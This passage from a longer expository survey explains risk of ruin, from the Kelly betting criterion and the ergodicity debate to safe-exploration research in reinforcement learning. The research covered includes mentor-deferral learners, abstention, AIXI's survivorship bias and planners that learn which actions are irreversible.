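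The rule also protects the gambler from losing everything. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so any bet with a chance of total loss makes the expected logarithm of wealth minus infinity. Ziemba's *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016) notes that a Kelly gambler who does not borrow can never go bankrupt if money is infinitely divisible. But like an infinite failure penalty, the rule cannot rank plans that all carry some chance of total loss.

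A gambler can avoid bankruptcy and still suffer large losses. Ziemba describes a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake, starting from a wealth of 1,000. In 1,000 runs, gamblers who staked the full Kelly amount finished with a median of 17,269, and 166 of them finished with more than 100,000, but the worst result was 18. Staking half the Kelly amount lowered the median to 8,043, but it raised the worst result to 145 and the number of gamblers who finished ahead from 870 to 954.

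### The reply from expected utility

The economist Paul Samuelson objected for decades to the Kelly rule because it maximises expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, and there is no reason why everyone's should be. Harry Markowitz defended it by pointing out that, with probability 1, a Kelly investor eventually overtakes an investor who sticks to a different fixed strategy with a lower growth rate, and stays ahead forever. But according to Ziemba, Markowitz also accepted that this does not mean someone with a finite life has to follow the rule.

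The growth argument assumes that luck stops mattering over a long enough series of gambles. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) shows why this does not hold for expected utility in general. Over a long horizon, an unusual share of good outcomes becomes extremely unlikely, but its effect on final wealth becomes extremely large. For a standard family of utility functions, a single unusual share ends up determining the best choice, and the investor acts like a Kelly investor who expects that share instead of the true one.

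In the coin game, someone with a utility of −1/w, where w is final wealth, dislikes losses more than a Kelly investor does and stakes about 12.5%. The Kelly rule would recommend the same stake if the coin landed heads 47.2% of the time. A fair coin has less than a one in 50 million chance of landing heads that rarely over 10,000 tosses, yet that case matters most to this person. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should give rare events so much influence. They also study people who value extreme wealth and dread extreme poverty. In the long run, such a person maximises a measure of growth, subject to the condition that the fear of ruin does not outweigh it. This resembles a constraint on failure, even though it comes from a single utility function.

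Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the charge that expected utility confuses one person with many. The theory ranks probability distributions, including those for one-time choices, and requires no assumption about averages over people or time. Their example starts with $10,000 and runs for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 99.99% and by 10^(−200,000) otherwise, so it has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million.

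Measured in powers of ten, A grows at −3 per round and B at 0.9999 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. The growth criterion therefore selects A, although almost everyone would choose B. A defender of the criterion can fairly reply that three rounds are too few for a long-run average to mean much, and that B would almost certainly end in disaster over 100,000 rounds. But then the right rule depends on the number of rounds. The example also shows a weakness in using the logarithm to represent ruin. A person with a billionth of a cent is as poor as one with a billionth of that, but the difference is a large loss on a logarithmic scale.

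Some evidence suggests that people adjust to the way gains accumulate. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, David Meder and colleagues found that people's choices fitted a nearly linear utility function when gambles added or subtracted money and a nearly logarithmic one when gambles multiplied it. As Doctor and colleagues describe the experiment, each person began each treatment with about $150 and made 312 choices between pairs of fifty-fifty gambles, ten of which were later selected at random to determine the payment. Commenting on a preliminary version, they object that the analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one, and that multiplicative gambles are harder to assess, which could make people more cautious. The change in behaviour is consistent with maximising growth, but the experiment does not rule out the difficulty of the multiplicative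 gambles as the cause.

*Beyond expected value* (2025) also applies the idea to reinforcement learning. It adds an estimate of growth over time to the usual expected reward, with a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. This could help an agent whose rewards compound, but an agent that can be destroyed still needs to model that possibility.

### Compounding with a real threshold

Many investors face both problems, because a lender or regulator may close their positions before their wealth reaches zero. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds a threshold for this kind of closure to the Kelly problem. An investor chooses a fixed fraction of wealth to stake in every round. If wealth falls to the threshold, betting ends and the investor keeps a smaller residual amount. The investor still aims to maximise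 the expected logarithm of final wealth.

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, each of 50 even-money bets wins with probability 55%, so the Kelly fraction is 10%. The threshold is 100 and the residual amount is 10. An investor far above the threshold should stake close to 10%, and one just above it should stake much less. For wealth that changes continuously, they prove that the best fraction is strictly below the Kelly fraction whenever the threshold can be reached. An observer who did not know about the threshold might conclude that investors near it were unusually risk-averse, even though all the investors had the same preferences.

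Over a very long horizon, the best fraction no longer depends on the residual amount. The loss at the threshold happens only once, while growth continues for as long as the investor survives, so what remains is to maximise

growth rate × probability of never reaching the threshold

For an investor whose wealth is twice the threshold, this gives about 60% of the Kelly fraction. Compared with the full Kelly fraction, this lowers the growth rate by 16% but raises the probability of never reaching the threshold from 50% to about 80%. The future growth lost through failure justifies caution even without any lasting penalty for failure, although a real investor could do better by changing the fraction as wealth moved away from the threshold.

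A threshold can also encourage larger bets. Suppose wealth is 105, the threshold is 100 and the residual amount is 90. An investor who stakes 22.2% and loses would have about 82 left, but receives 90 because the position closes. Someone else bears part of the loss, while the investor keeps the whole of any gain. Zhang and colleagues find that the best stake can then exceed the Kelly fraction. This requires a single bet large enough to take wealth from above the threshold to below the residual amount, so it cannot happen when wealth changes continuously.

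## How to learn which actions are fatal without taking them

An investor who keeps clear of a threshold has to know where it is and how often the bets win. An agent usually learns such things by trial and error, which works when losses are recoverable. The can-collecting robot can search on a low battery, run flat a few times with a penalty of 3 each time, and then decide whether searching is worthwhile. If a flat battery wrecks the robot, it cannot use what it learned from the failure. Learning a failure penalty from experience has the same weakness, because the agent has to fail before the penalty can affect its choices.

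Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Other work lets the agent start again after each attempt. These assumptions suit a simulator or a board game better than a surgical robot.

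### Two untried buttons

Regret is the expected reward of a reference policy minus the expected reward of the learner. The reference is usually the best possible policy, but it can also be a human expert's policy. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, and the average loss per step then shrinks to zero.

Suppose a learner faces two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 per press and the other nothing. It can press each once and then stick with the better one, so its regret is at most 1 however long it continues. Now suppose the first press is permanent. One button leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a state with no reward and no exit. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner can't observe anything beforehand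 that distinguishes the buttons, and if it guesses wrong, its regret after T steps is T − 1. Flipping a coin gives an average regret of (T − 1)/2, which still grows in proportion to T.

Adding a safe third option does not help. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A learner that waits forever loses about T/2 compared with a policy that always presses the good button. A learner that waits for k steps and then guesses loses k/2 while waiting, and then has an even chance of losing the rewards of the remaining T − k steps, so its average regret is also about T/2.

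A low-regret guarantee thus requires a further assumption, such as that the learner knows the dangers in advance or has access to someone who does. The alternative is to weaken the guarantee to exclude losses the learner can no longer recover.

### Exploring until something fatal happens

One such weaker guarantee is asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value achievable from its current position, with probability 1, in every computable environment. An agent stuck in a pit it can't escape can meet this standard, since no other policy would do better from there.

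Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent must explore dangerously to meet even this standard. If an agent meets it, then for any event, including the agent's own destruction, the probability is 1 that the event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than negligible probability.

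The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try every sequence of actions again and again. Suppose the agent has jumped off a wall 100 times without any benefit and will never do it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st jump. The agent would fall short of the optimum in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works after any number of jumps and for any other sequence of actions.

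If each attempt at a sequence of actions has at least some fixed probability of destroying the agent, repeating the sequence forever makes destruction certain. This is true even if the attempts become so rare that the average risk per step tends to zero, because the agent still makes infinitely many of them.

The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to obtain nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. Even without this assumption, its conclusion still holds for all agents known to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

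The conclusion is less bleak than the paper's title. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer be destroyed by anything it does, because they think an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before that was true. But the theorem would also cover an agent that had made its surroundings permanently safe. It also sets no timescale, so an agent could operate productively for a very long time before the fatal attempt.

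An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a 50% chance of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring and may never get the better reward.

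People also leave some questions untested because the test could kill them. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose the action whenever the agent explores. The more the agent expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. But the mentor must be trustworthy, and the agent is an idealisation that weighs every computable environment against its experience.

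### When to ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, look for a guarantee that does not require Bayesian reasoning over all possible environments. At each step the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe on every step.

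Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as the mission gets longer, because sublinear regret would allow a falling average risk that can still add up to certain failure. They also require the proportion of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, since surviving a step does not reveal how dangerous it was.

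To act without asking every time, the agent has to apply advice from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues call the necessary assumption local generalisation. If x and x′ are two situations, taking the action the mentor recommends for x′ when the agent is really in x changes the probability of survival on that step by at most

L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues later illustrated this with X-rays that show spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, a good measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart.

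This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor for help on a vanishing proportion of steps, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor is certain to survive. They represent the possible situations by the numbers from 0 to 1 and divide them into equal sections. Each section has a right action, which is perfectly safe, and a wrong one, whose risk rises from zero at the edges to a peak in the middle. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the others.

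Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions during a million-step mission. The wrong action has an average risk of 0.0025%. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Its average risk per step is therefore at least 0.0011%, and its chance of surviving the mission is about 1 in 80,000.

The number of sections matters. With fewer than 1,000, the agent could ask about every one. With a million, each wrong action would do so little harm that an agent could be wrong on every step and still have at least a 61% chance of survival.

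### An agent that needs its mentor less and less

The impossibility result depends on a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that this policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Policies that brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes for a distant obstacle but not for a nearer one. In the construction with sections, the dimension equals the number of sections and grows with the length of the mission. The guarantee also requires either that situations are not too concentrated in a few places or that the class satisfies a stricter condition.

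The algorithm keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies. On a small proportion of steps, chosen at random, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. On other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. If the mentor has recommended that policy's action in a sufficiently similar situation, the algorithm takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

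The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Suppose a single number describes each situation, L is 1 and the mission has a million steps. The agent then acts alone only within a distance of 0.0001 of suitable earlier advice, so a mistake adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk on that step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, which together add at most about 1 percentage point.

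If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on regret and on the proportion of steps with a question shrink as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and T^(−1/(4n+2)), again up to constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret | Proportion of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

With ten numbers, the bound on questions would not fall to 10% until the mission had 10^42 steps. The theorem shows that an agent can become independent of its mentor, but not that a robot with a camera would do so in a useful time.

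The decline also appears when comparing longer missions with shorter ones, not as a single mission progresses. An agent with a longer mission uses a stricter similarity check from the start, so its total risk is lower. Low regret only means that the agent survives nearly as well as its mentor, so an agent whose mentor is likely to fail is also likely to fail.

In this model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible dynamics, where the agent also has to earn reward. Plaut and colleagues start the mentor and the agent in the same state, and each then continues from the states its own actions lead to. If the agent falls into a trap, its regret therefore includes all the reward the mentor goes on to earn. They prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T, even with infinitely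 many states. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finitely many states, all of which an agent can eventually ask about.

The proof splits regret into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. The agent never observes payoffs, so its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues use payoff functions that describe the transition probabilities to limit how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. Total regret over T steps is then at most T + 1 times the bound on the total extra risk. If that bound is 1% over a million steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's regret is at most about 10,000 out of a possible million.

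Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. The agent also learns only from the mentor's answers. The model has no equivalent of near misses, such as a bad but survivable case of food poisoning that makes a person more careful about food.

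### Doing nothing when no mentor is available

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an option to abstain. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it can follow this policy, which gives a reward of at most 1 but with no lower limit, or abstain for a reward of 0. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what reward the policy would have given. The expected reward for following the policy is positive in the most familiar situation and changes by at most L for each unit of distance from it.

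An agent that always follows the policy on the first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution doesn't always keep regret low. Suppose every situation lies at a distance of T. Following the policy might yield a reward of 1 every time, or it might lose about L × T on the first attempt, which could cancel the possible gains of the whole mission. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this case.

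Liaw and Plaut's algorithm tests the policy only within a distance of ln T, the natural logarithm of the mission's length. It divides this region into small cells, follows the policy in each cell until the results show that it does harm there, and abstains everywhere else. For a million steps and L = 1, the region has a radius of about 14, so the expected loss from any single test is not much more than 14. If the situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, regret is sublinear.

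This method works because every loss the agent risks is small compared with the length of the mission. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model stops being catastrophic if the mission is long enough, and suggest studying inescapable traps instead. Theirs is therefore a better model of very high costs than of absorbing failure. It also requires a safe way to do nothing, which a surgeon halfway through an operation does not have.

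### Why survival is weak evidence of safety

An agent that learns only from its own history cannot learn from its own death, because that history never includes it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, the idealised agent whose models can leave some probability unassigned, becomes more confident of its safety each time it survives a risk. They compare each risky environment with a safe version that never kills the agent but produces the same observations and rewards in the same relative proportions. They show in their Theorem 10 that the ratio of the agent's belief in the risky environment to its belief in the safe one can never increase. Each time the agent survives a step that had a probability p of killing it, this ratio is multiplied by 1 − p.

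Suppose that the true hazard is 1% per step and that the agent starts with equal belief in the two environments.

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky environment | Estimated risk on the next step | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% | 1% |
| 300 | 4.7% | 0.047% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 0.0065% | 1% |

A more pessimistic agent makes the same error later. If it starts 99.9% sure of the danger, it considers the safe environment more likely after surviving about 690 steps.

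Theorem 11 extends the result by showing that AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying on the next step tends to zero, whatever the true probability is. If the true probability is a constant 1%, the agent will almost certainly die long before it reaches this limit, but its estimate will already be badly wrong after a few hundred steps.

The agent's updating is rational. If 1,000 agents start in each environment, about 49 survive 300 steps in the risky one and all 1,000 survive in the safe one. A randomly chosen survivor therefore has a 4.7% chance of being in the risky environment, which is the probability the agent calculates. This estimate is right on average over the survivors, but much too low for the 49 still in danger.

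Martin and colleagues note that the agent does not necessarily conclude that it is immortal. In their example, one action is safe and another takes the agent over a cliff. The agent never jumps, and its experience on safe ground is equally likely whether or not jumping is fatal, so it keeps its original belief that jumping might kill it. Only an agent that takes risks and survives them comes to believe they are less likely to kill it.

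### Reading irreversibility from recorded data

Someone who recorded all 2,000 agents would see about 951 deaths and could estimate the risk without dying. An agent can therefore learn from recorded data about failures it has not experienced.

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) use the order of events to find irreversible actions. They train a model to put pairs of events from recorded runs into chronological order. If a robot moves a cup back and forth between two shelves, each position sometimes comes before the other, so the model can do little better than guess. If the robot drops the cup and breaks it, the intact cup always comes before the broken one. Events that always appear in the same order are therefore likely to have an irreversible step between them. The method needs no model of physics, which learning agents usually lack, according to Google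 Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method that trains a classifier to detect when the agent is in an irreversible state, so that the agent can ask for outside help. This suits a robot that is stuck in a corner, because a person can move it, but it doesn't protect a robot from breaking, because the classifier detects the irreversible state only after the robot has entered it.

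*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the chronological method for comparing events only within a fixed window of time, which can make it miss a longer route back. It also criticises the method's single threshold for blocking actions, because different parts of an environment may need different thresholds. The paper's alternative keeps a running estimate of whether the agent can return within a set number of steps, and adds an operation that restores an earlier state. Restoring a state is easy in a simulator but impossible when it would mean rebuilding a destroyed machine.

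The order in which events occur is also imperfect evidence of danger, because a permanent change, such as scratched paint, can be harmless. And if everyone in the data drove from the depot to the airport and nobody drove back, a model could wrongly classify the trip as irreversible.

### A planner that learns the way back is closed

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded data to plan from camera images. A latent world model turns each image into a list of numbers and predicts how actions will change the list. The usual planner makes one prediction for each plan and picks the plan whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal.

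In their main example, an agent can cross a patch of ice or go around it. The direct route takes 10 steps, each a block of five actions, but halfway across there is a 50% chance that the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Counting a failure as 50 steps, the expected time is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30

The detour takes 20 steps, so it is better. The usual planner crosses the ice anyway, partly because its model learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. The average of crossing and falling is a point between them, so the model never predicts the fall.

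Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no planner can fully overcome this problem if it is given only the average effects of its actions. They construct a second environment in which the direct route leads through the average point and is safe. The planner receives the same information in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. With the numbers above, always taking the detour wastes 10 steps in the safe environment, and always crossing wastes 10 steps on average in the risky one.

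Predicting several separate futures reveals the fall, but the planner also has to recognise how bad it is. A fallen agent may be quite close to the goal. Measuring distance by travel time does not help if the measure is symmetric, meaning that it gives the same time in both directions. Falling takes one step, so a symmetric measure also puts the fallen agent one step away from where it stood on the ice. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point cannot be shorter than the direct distance, then gives

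time from the fall to the goal ≤ 1 + time from the ice to the goal

A symmetric measure therefore penalizes a fatal fall by at most one extra step. The planner also counts steps along the way, and Chowdhury and colleagues show that under ideal conditions a fall can raise the total score of a predicted future by at most three times the number of steps the planner looks ahead, or 15 if it looks five steps ahead. If crossing safely scores 10, falling scores at most 25 and the two futures average at most 17.5, so the planner still prefers the ice to a 20-step detour.

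A planner called CoLaP learns to estimate the time from one image to another, and the estimate can differ by direction. Training pushes up the estimated time between randomly chosen images, while keeping consecutive images from the same recording at most about one step apart. The recordings show agents falling through the ice, so the estimated time into the fall stays short. No recording shows an agent climbing out, so training can push the estimated time in that direction up to a fixed cap. The planner thus learns that the fall is irreversible without anyone labelling it as a failure.

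CoLaP still requires that some agent has already fallen. It also used the simulator's record of the agent's position to find the rare moments when a fall could happen and learn from them more often. It treats irreversible failure as a finite cost, equal in the ideal case to the rest of the episode, so the planner would cross the ice if the detour took 35 steps instead of 20.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both parts of the method on four simulated tasks in which nearly all failures came from the irreversible hazard. The table gives the average success rates.

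| Measure of distance to the goal | One averaged future | Eight separate futures |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between lists of numbers | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Symmetric travel time | – | 61.1% |
| Asymmetric travel time | 67.9% | 88.9% |

With eight futures, the planner succeeded 88.9% of the time using the asymmetric measure and 61.1% using the symmetric one, which was no better than the 61.9% with its original distance. This is strong evidence that the planner has to represent which actions can't be undone, at least when its predictions are good. A planner that used one averaged future still trailed the full version of CoLaP by 12 to 26 percentage points, even when it computed at least 20 times as many candidate plans.

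The full version can also change its plan after an observation. Suppose two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps, but one is locked and choosing it wastes 8 steps. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, while checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this flexibility helps only if the useful observation comes before the irreversible outcome. On the four hazard tasks, where failure came without warning, it added only 1 to 4 percentage points.

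Over all nine tasks in the study, CoLaP succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the published planner that used the same world model. It was best or tied for best on the six navigation and reaching tasks, but other methods beat it on all three manipulation tasks:

| Task | CoLaP | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Push a block past a pit | 13.5% | 42.0% |
| Push a block without the pusher falling into a pit | 50.5% | 65.5% |
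| Carry a cube past a hole | 0.5% | 32.5% |

In the cube task, the robot's arm filled most of the image, and the world model captured little about the cube's position. The planner dropped the cube and moved the arm to its position in the goal image. In the first pit task, the safe route began by moving the pusher away from its position in the goal image. The planner looked only five steps ahead and rarely completed that route, while the published planner pushed the block straight across and succeeded 37.5% of the time. These rates count a block that never arrives and a block that falls into the pit as equal failures, so CoLaP may have lost fewer blocks than its score suggests.
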